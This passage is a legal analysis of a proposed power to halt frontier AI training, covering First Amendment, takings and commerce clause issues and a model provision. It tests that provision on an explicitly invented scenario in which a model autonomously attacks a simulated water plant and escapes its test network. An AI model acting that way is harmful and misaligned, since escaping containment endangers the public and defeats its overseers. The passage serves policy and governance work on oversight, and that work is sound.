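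A developer would argue that the First Amendment also protects training, because its engineers choose the data and decide which answers to reward, much as an editor chooses what to print. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech." Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what models produce, partly because users have a right to receive it. On that view, stopping a training run restricts speech by stopping the means of producing it, as stopping a printing press would. In 1983 the Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, even though the tax did not refer to what they printed.

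The government would answer that a model's weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read. Programmers do not exchange ideas by reading them, so the reason for protecting code in *Junger* does not apply. Alan Rozenshtein made a similar argument in 2024 against a general right to distribute weights. Training is even further from expression, because a developer running chips in a closed data center is not yet communicating with anyone. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that even a model's answers are not speech, since no person means to say them. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison reach the same conclusion in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025).

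Recent rulings tend to support the government's position, although none concerns training. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which concerned computer files for printing guns, the Third Circuit refused to treat all code as protected and required courts to examine what the particular code expresses.

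The government could also accept that training is speech and argue that the halt targets something other than expression. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The order targeted what the program did when someone ran it, so intermediate scrutiny applied, as it later did in the TikTok case. Under *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the government might not have to meet even that test. New York wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution, and the Supreme Court held that the closure did not require First Amendment review. A developer would reply that the prostitution had nothing to do with selling books, whereas the same training produces both the model's dangerous abilities and its answers.

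A drafter would therefore be sensible to assume intermediate scrutiny. A court applying it might ask why the Secretary stopped the whole run when only one stage created the danger. Congress could prepare for that question by requiring the Secretary to explain in the finding why a narrower order would not work.

### Reasons that would bring strict scrutiny

If a court treats training as speech, the case may depend on the reason for the halt. The table shows how courts would probably treat five possible reasons.

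| Reason for the halt | Likely review |
|---|---|
| The model copied itself out of its test environment | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
| The model can attack computer systems without human help | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
| The model gives users secret information about making a nerve agent | Possibly strict scrutiny, which the government could survive |
| The model spreads misinformation or favors one political party | Strict scrutiny, which the government would almost certainly fail |
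| The developer criticized the President | Unlawful retaliation, whatever the statute allows |

The nerve agent case is difficult because the danger lies in the information the model provides. The closest precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Congress had made it a crime to give terrorist groups training or expert advice, and activists wanted to teach two such groups how to use international law peacefully. The Supreme Court applied a demanding standard because the law depended on what the activists said, but upheld the law. A halt meant to keep people from learning how to make a nerve agent serves at least as strong a purpose. The FRONTIER Act also excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, which would help show that the restriction is narrow.

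The Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence lists the ability to deceive humans as a warning sign. A ban on models that can say false things would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). A ground for halting training that is limited to deception in the developer's own safety tests would be easier to defend.

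A developer can claim retaliation under the First Amendment without showing that training is speech, because its public statements plainly are. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the administration's blacklisting of Anthropic, finding that it was probably punishment for the company's public criticism. Even the clearest halt statute would give no defense to a Secretary who used it to punish a developer for such criticism.

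Treating training as speech would also make the FRONTIER Act's delay in court review harder to justify. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly if they wanted to block a film. A developer would argue that the Act's 45 days without ordinary review is too long to meet that requirement.

### Whether the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A physical seizure almost always counts as a taking. In 1943 the government seized and ran a coal mine to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that it owed the owner compensation. A training halt leaves the chips and weights with the developer, so the developer would have to prove a regulatory taking, meaning a restriction so severe that it amounts to a seizure. If an order required the company to hand over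 its weights or let the government use its chips, the coal mine case would be the closer precedent.

The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1958. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that their miners and machinery would move to copper and other metals that the military needed. Within 60 days the owners had to stop all work except what kept the mines safe and in repair. The order lasted almost 33 months, until June 1945. Six companies sought compensation, and the government estimated its possible liability at $30 million to $60 million.

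The mining companies lost. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had not occupied the mines and had no use for the gold. He also thought that temporary economic restrictions were "insignificant" compared with the lives and freedom people lose in a war. Parts of the order are worth copying in a halt statute. It exempted small mines, let owners appeal if they faced exceptional hardship, and allowed enough maintenance to keep the mines safe. A developer under a halt would similarly need to keep its stored weights secure.

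A developer would point out that Burton relied on the war. Justice John Harlan, dissenting from the Supreme Court's ruling, thought the closure was a temporary taking because it deprived the owners of all profitable use of their mines. He reasoned that the government had obtained everything it wanted from the mines, because closing them released the miners. But the government would halt AI training because it was dangerous, not to free workers or equipment for some other government purpose, and courts have long been reluctant to require payment for safety rules.

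Outside wartime, the leading case on temporary bans is the Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Runoff from new buildings was clouding Lake Tahoe, and a planning agency banned nearly all construction on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that losing all use of their land for any period is automatically a taking. The Court disagreed, 6–3, reasoning that land regains its value when a ban ends and that a duty to pay for every delay would push officials to rush their decisions. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that the government would have to pay rent if it leased the land for the same period.

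Courts instead weigh the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. These three factors come from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which concerned a ban on building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal.

The developer has a better argument on economic impact than the landowners had. Lots at Lake Tahoe stood empty for an average of 25 years before their owners built on them, so a 32-month halt to building made little difference. An AI model can become outdated within a year, and lifting the order would not restore its lead over competitors. At the August 2026 median rental price, 100,000 idle H100 chips would also cost about $1.1 billion over the 135 days that the FRONTIER Act's first two orders can last. However, courts compare the loss with the whole property. The developer could still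 use the chips to serve customers or train other models, and the unfinished model might be a small part of what it owns.

The developer's expectations would favor the government in any run that started after the law passed, because the developer would have invested knowing that the Secretary could stop it. A run already under way is a harder case. On the character of the action, the purpose of preventing mass casualties helps the government, but the focus on one company does not. The Court observed in the Tahoe case that a general ban is less likely to single out individual owners, and suggested that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism." Three renewals under the FRONTIER Act would bring a halt to 405 days, after which the developer's claim would be more serious.

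Even a successful takings claim would rarely end a halt. Courts generally will not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation, as the Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A developer would normally bring that suit in the Court of Federal Claims. The FRONTIER Act sends challenges to a different court in Washington, so Congress should add that this rule does not affect suits for compensation. Otherwise a developer might argue that a judge should lift the order because it had no way to get compensation.

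The halt power thus does not need a compensation clause to be valid, but a narrow one could partly answer the complaint that a developer cannot recover its losses after a mistaken halt. Congress could cover documented costs, such as rent on idle chips, when a court finds that the Secretary had no adequate basis for the order. A general promise to pay would reward companies for starting dangerous runs, and a Secretary worried about the budget might hesitate to stop one.

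Congress drafted such a clause poorly for the gold mine owners in 1952. It let them sue "notwithstanding any statute of limitations," and the parties argued over whether Congress had promised to pay or had only waived the deadline. Burton held that it had only waived the deadline. Justice Felix Frankfurter found the text ambiguous and would have sent the question back to the lower court. He noted that other statutes of this kind expressly deny any "inference of liability." A halt statute should specify which costs the government will pay and state that paying them does not concede a taking.

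### Training inside one state

Congress would rely on its power to regulate interstate commerce, and a developer would have only a weak argument that training a model in Texas on its own chips is local activity beyond that power. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. Companies train large models with imported chips to sell services across the country. *Hodel*, the 1981 case that upheld emergency orders to close coal mines, also rejected a claim that surface mining was too local for Congress to regulate.

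A halt tells a company to stop an activity, which distinguishes it from the mandate in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a case the developer might cite. There, five justices concluded that the commerce power does not let Congress force people to buy health insurance. The least certain case is a university that trains a model for research and never sells it. *Raich* probably covers that too. Congress could strengthen the government's position by finding in the statute that large training runs, taken together, substantially affect interstate commerce.

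## A model provision tested on three orders

A short halt provision can answer most of these objections. The text below is an illustration written for this reference, not part of any bill. A full statute would also need penalties, inspections and a duty to report dangerous test results.

> 1. *Power.* The Secretary of Commerce may order a developer to suspend, or not to begin, all or part of the training of a covered model.
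> 2. *Coverage.* A covered model is any AI model that a developer has trained, is training or plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any earlier training by another developer.
> 3. *Finding.* The Secretary must first find in writing, with facts and reasons, that (a) the training is likely to contribute materially to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage before the developer can remove the danger by other means, and (b) a narrower order would not be enough.
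> 4. *Scope.* An order may bind one developer or, if the finding applies to all of them, every developer of a covered model.
> 5. *Term.* An order takes effect on service and ends after 90 days. The Secretary may not issue another order on substantially the same facts.
> 6. *Extension.* An order continues beyond 90 days only if Congress enacts a law extending it.
> 7. *Notice.* Within 3 days of issuing an order, the Secretary must send it and the finding to both chambers of Congress and publish them, omitting classified information and trade secrets.
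> 8. *Review.* A developer may challenge an order immediately in the United States District Court for the District of Columbia. Within 10 days of a request, the court must decide whether to suspend the order. It may do so if the developer is likely to win and suspension would not seriously endanger the public.
> 9. *Exclusivity.* No officer or employee of the executive branch, including the President, may stop the training of a covered model because of what the model can or might do, except under this section or a later law that expressly authorizes the action.

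| Clause | Reason for it | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Power | After *Learning Resources*, the government cannot safely rely on a general verb such as "regulate." | Very likely |
| 2. Coverage | Congress sets the number because, under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide what a word like "advanced" means. | Very likely |
| 3. Finding | The defined danger gives the Secretary the guidance that Congress must supply under *Consumers' Research*. | Very likely under current law |
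| 4. Scope | The clause mentions every developer because the Supreme Court refused to infer power over a whole industry in *West Virginia v. EPA*. | Uncertain for an order against everyone |
| 5. Term | A fixed number of days lets the government argue, as in *United Steelworkers*, that Congress decided how much interference to allow. | Very likely |
| 6. Extension | Only a new law can extend an order, because *Chadha* rules out a decision by one chamber or a committee. | Uncertain if the new law names one company |
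| 7. Notice | Congress needs the facts before it can vote, and the Court approved reporting duties in *Chadha*. | Very likely |
| 8. Review | Early access to a judge avoids the delay that made the suspension in *Barry v. Barchi* unlawful. | Uncertain as to the 10-day deadline |
| 9. Exclusivity | Under *Youngstown*, a president's power is weakest against the will of Congress, so the clause states that will. | Uncertain at the edges |

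An order against every developer raises the question of whether each is entitled to its own hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Denver property owners had no right to individual hearings when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%. It reasoned that such hearings are impracticable when a rule applies to more than a few people. But perhaps only ten companies train models above 10^26 operations, and a court might think that is few enough to give each a hearing.

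Clause 8 gives a judge ten days to rule on a request for a temporary suspension. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a law that automatically suspended certain prison injunctions if a judge did not rule in time, but it left open whether a deadline could be so short that it interfered with the courts' own power. Ten days is probably long enough, since judges often rule on such requests within days. Clause 8 does not specify what happens if the judge is late, so Congress should add that the order then stays in force.

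### The invented facts

Justice Jackson's Youngstown opinion sorts presidential actions into three categories, based on whether Congress has authorized the action, been silent about it or opposed it. Dozens of cases on executive power have cited these categories, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*. The same order to halt AI training can fall into any of the three.

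Suppose a developer called Alder starts a training run on January 10, 2028. The run uses 100,000 H100 chips and will take about 87 days to complete the planned 3 × 10^26 operations. On January 28, Alder's engineers test a saved copy of the model. Without human help, the copy takes over the controls of a simulated city water plant in 31 of 100 attempts. A copy saved a week earlier did so twice. In 9 of the 31 attempts, the newer copy also gets out of the test network and reaches a company server connected to the internet.

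Alder tells the Commerce Department the next day. It wants to continue training while it repairs the network, which it expects to take six weeks. (The speed of the report matters. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast, and in 15 days Alder would complete about a sixth of its run.)

### An order that meets every condition

Congress enacted the model provision in June 2027. On February 1, 2028, the Secretary orders Alder to suspend the run for 90 days, until May 1. The Secretary finds in writing that the model's attacks are becoming more reliable, that it has already escaped the test network, and that a successful attack on a real water plant could kill more than 50 people. The Secretary also finds that Alder has no isolated computers large enough to continue the run safely. Congress receives the order on February 3. Alder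 sues on February 4, and on February 14 the judge declines to suspend the order.

By February 1, Alder has used only about 7.6 × 10^25 operations, so it could argue that no frontier model exists yet under the FRONTIER Act's definition. Clause 2 prevents that argument because Alder plans to use three times the threshold.

The order falls in Youngstown category one because Congress expressly gave the Secretary the power to stop training. Alder can still challenge the evidence by arguing that a simulated plant is easier to attack than a real one, or that the finding does not explain how the model would cause 50 deaths. If the judge agreed, the order would no longer satisfy clause 3. The government would then lose the benefit of category one and could not defend the order by citing how serious the danger seemed.

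A small procedural mistake is less likely to void an order. If the Secretary sent the notice to Congress two days late, Alder would argue that the order was void. But in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department had missed a 120-day deadline for deciding whether a county had misused federal money, and the Supreme Court held that the department could still recover it. Courts usually hesitate to cancel an agency's power over a missed deadline unless Congress has specified that consequence, and Clause 7 doesn't specify it. If Congress considers prompt notice essential, it should add that an order lapses when the notice is late.

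### The same order with no statute

Now suppose Congress never enacted the provision or any similar law. On February 1, 2028, the President orders Alder to stop training for 90 days, relying on presidential power alone. The test results are the same, and the President's lawyers copy the Secretary's finding word for word.

This order falls in category two at best. Jackson expected events to weigh heavily in such cases, and the government would emphasize that the model had already left its test network. It could also cite *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). President Taft had withdrawn more than three million acres of public land from private oil claims, although a statute had opened such land to them. The Supreme Court upheld the withdrawal because presidents had made similar ones for decades and Congress had never objected.

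Alder has two good answers. Presidents have no such history of stopping AI training, and the government does not own Alder's chips as it owned the oil land. Alder would also cite defense production law to argue that the order belongs in category three.

Enforcement would be difficult even if the order were lawful. Without a halt statute, violating the order would carry no fine or prison term, so the government would have to ask a judge for an injunction. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government sought injunctions to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, mainly because of the First Amendment. Justice Thurgood Marshall instead relied on Congress's refusal to give the President the power he was asking the courts to enforce.

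### An order on the ninety-first day

In the version in which Congress enacted the provision and the Secretary issued a valid order, Alder has repaired its network by late April. But the model still takes over the simulated plant in 33 of 100 attempts, and engineers have found another way it could escape. The House passes an extension on April 25, but the Senate does not vote, and the order ends on May 1. On May 2 the President orders Alder to keep the run suspended for another 60 days.

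The danger is about the same as it was on February 1, but this order falls in category three. Clause 5 bars the Secretary from issuing a second order on these facts, clause 6 leaves the extension to Congress, and clause 9 bars the President from bypassing these limits. Truman's position in 1952 was similar. As Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes, he could have used an 80-day procedure, but it came from a law that Congress had passed over his veto.

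The government sometimes wins in category three. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the State Department disregard a law on how to record the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem, because the Constitution gives the President alone the power to recognize foreign governments and their territory. To win against Alder, the government would need a similar exclusive power over commercial research inside the United States, and the Constitution does not seem to grant one. The government would have a better argument if the model had escaped and was attacking real water plants, since presidents may respond to attacks on the country. Even then, it would have to explain why stopping Alder's training run would help stop the escaped copy.

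### How each limit affects other orders

The 90-day term helps the Secretary in February because it makes the power look modest, but it hurts the President in May. The finding's precise definition of the danger likewise makes an order that meets it easier to defend, but gives a developer a clear argument against an order based on a lesser danger.

The table shows which category each order would probably fall in, with and without the exclusivity clause.

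| Order | With clause 9 | Without clause 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary's order of February 1 | One | One |
| The same order, with notice to Congress two days late | Probably one | Probably one |
| An order by the President on February 1 with no written finding | Three | Two or three |
| An order based on a risk of $500 million in theft | Three | Two or three |
| A presidential order against a run planned at 9 × 10^25 operations | Two at best | Two at best |
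| The President's order of May 2 | Three | Probably three |

The President would have difficulty in the last row even without clause 9, the exclusivity clause. The Taft-Hartley Act had no such clause, and Jackson still put the steel seizure in category three because of what Congress had enacted. A court could likewise infer from clauses 5 and 6 that Congress wanted to decide on extensions itself. Clause 9 makes that inference unnecessary. It matters most in the third and fourth rows, where the government could otherwise argue that Congress had limited only the Secretary.

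A 180-day order would have helped in May, because it would have lasted until July 30 and given Alder more time to fix the model and Congress more time to vote. But it would have been harder to defend in February. Alder would point out that it had only about 65 days of training left when the order arrived, and argue that a halt nearly three times as long was out of proportion.

### The case for leaving exclusivity out

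Congress cannot list every danger in advance. Suppose a model under training began committing thousands of small thefts, none large enough to meet clause 3. With clause 9 in force, the President could not order a halt until Congress passed another law. Without clause 9, the President could at least try to defend an order in category two. Justice Clark took a similar view of emergencies in the steel case.

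A president who believes that a catastrophe is near may also act regardless of the clause, and surveillance law offers some evidence of this. In 1978 Congress made two sets of statutes the "exclusive means" of domestic electronic surveillance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to monitor some international communications without court orders. His administration argued that Congress had permitted this when it authorized military force against those responsible for the attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information* explains that the argument relied on an exception for surveillance "authorized by statute." The authorization of force was a statute, though it did not mention surveillance.

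Congress closed that gap in 2008 by replacing the exception with one that requires "express statutory authorization," according to GovInfo. The present exclusivity clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 1812*, uses the same words, and Clause 9 follows this wording. But the Supreme Court never ruled on the surveillance program, so it is uncertain how strictly judges would enforce such a clause against a president who claimed to be preventing an attack.

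A clause of this kind also cannot fully control later Congresses. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about sentences for crack cocaine, the Supreme Court wrote that a later Congress may override an earlier law expressly or by implication. If Congress passed a broad AI emergency law in 2031 without mentioning training, the government could argue that it implicitly overrode clause 9. The requirement of express wording would count against that reading, but it could not prevent a court from adopting it if the new law's meaning was clear enough.

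### The case for including it

Without exclusivity, an administration could treat the statute's limits as optional. If the statute allowed a 90-day halt only after a finding, the administration could instead use an export law that requires neither a finding nor an end date. A court might eventually reject that choice, but Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours and never got a ruling. Lau and colleagues report that even after lifting the controls, the Commerce Department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate." Under Clause 9, a developer would know on the first day whether such an order was lawful, and government lawyers would have a reason to warn the Secretary before the letter went out.

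Clause 9 would also be harder to evade than the FRONTIER Act's version, which covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Clause 9 applies to any halt based on what the model can or might do, so an official could not avoid it by describing the danger as espionage. It does not affect halts for unrelated reasons, such as an unsafe electrical system at the data center. There would still be disputes over motive, but fewer.

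The argument from unforeseen dangers is serious, but it supports a short exception better than it supports omitting the clause. Surveillance law has such exceptions, which give the government time to seek permission without removing the need for it. The Attorney General can approve emergency surveillance before a judge does, but must apply to the court within seven days. The President may order surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war.

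Clause 6 needs a similar exception, because Congress can easily miss a deadline. Another surveillance power, Section 702, expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it. Lau and colleagues report that agencies still expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027. A halt order under the model provision could not continue this way if Congress missed the deadline.

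Congress could let the Secretary extend an order once, by 15 days, if the Secretary makes a new finding and asks Congress for a longer extension. Under *Chadha*, the extra days could not depend on whether the House has already passed a bill. The extension would keep the order against Alder in force until May 16. If the Senate still had not voted, a presidential order on May 17 would fall in category three.
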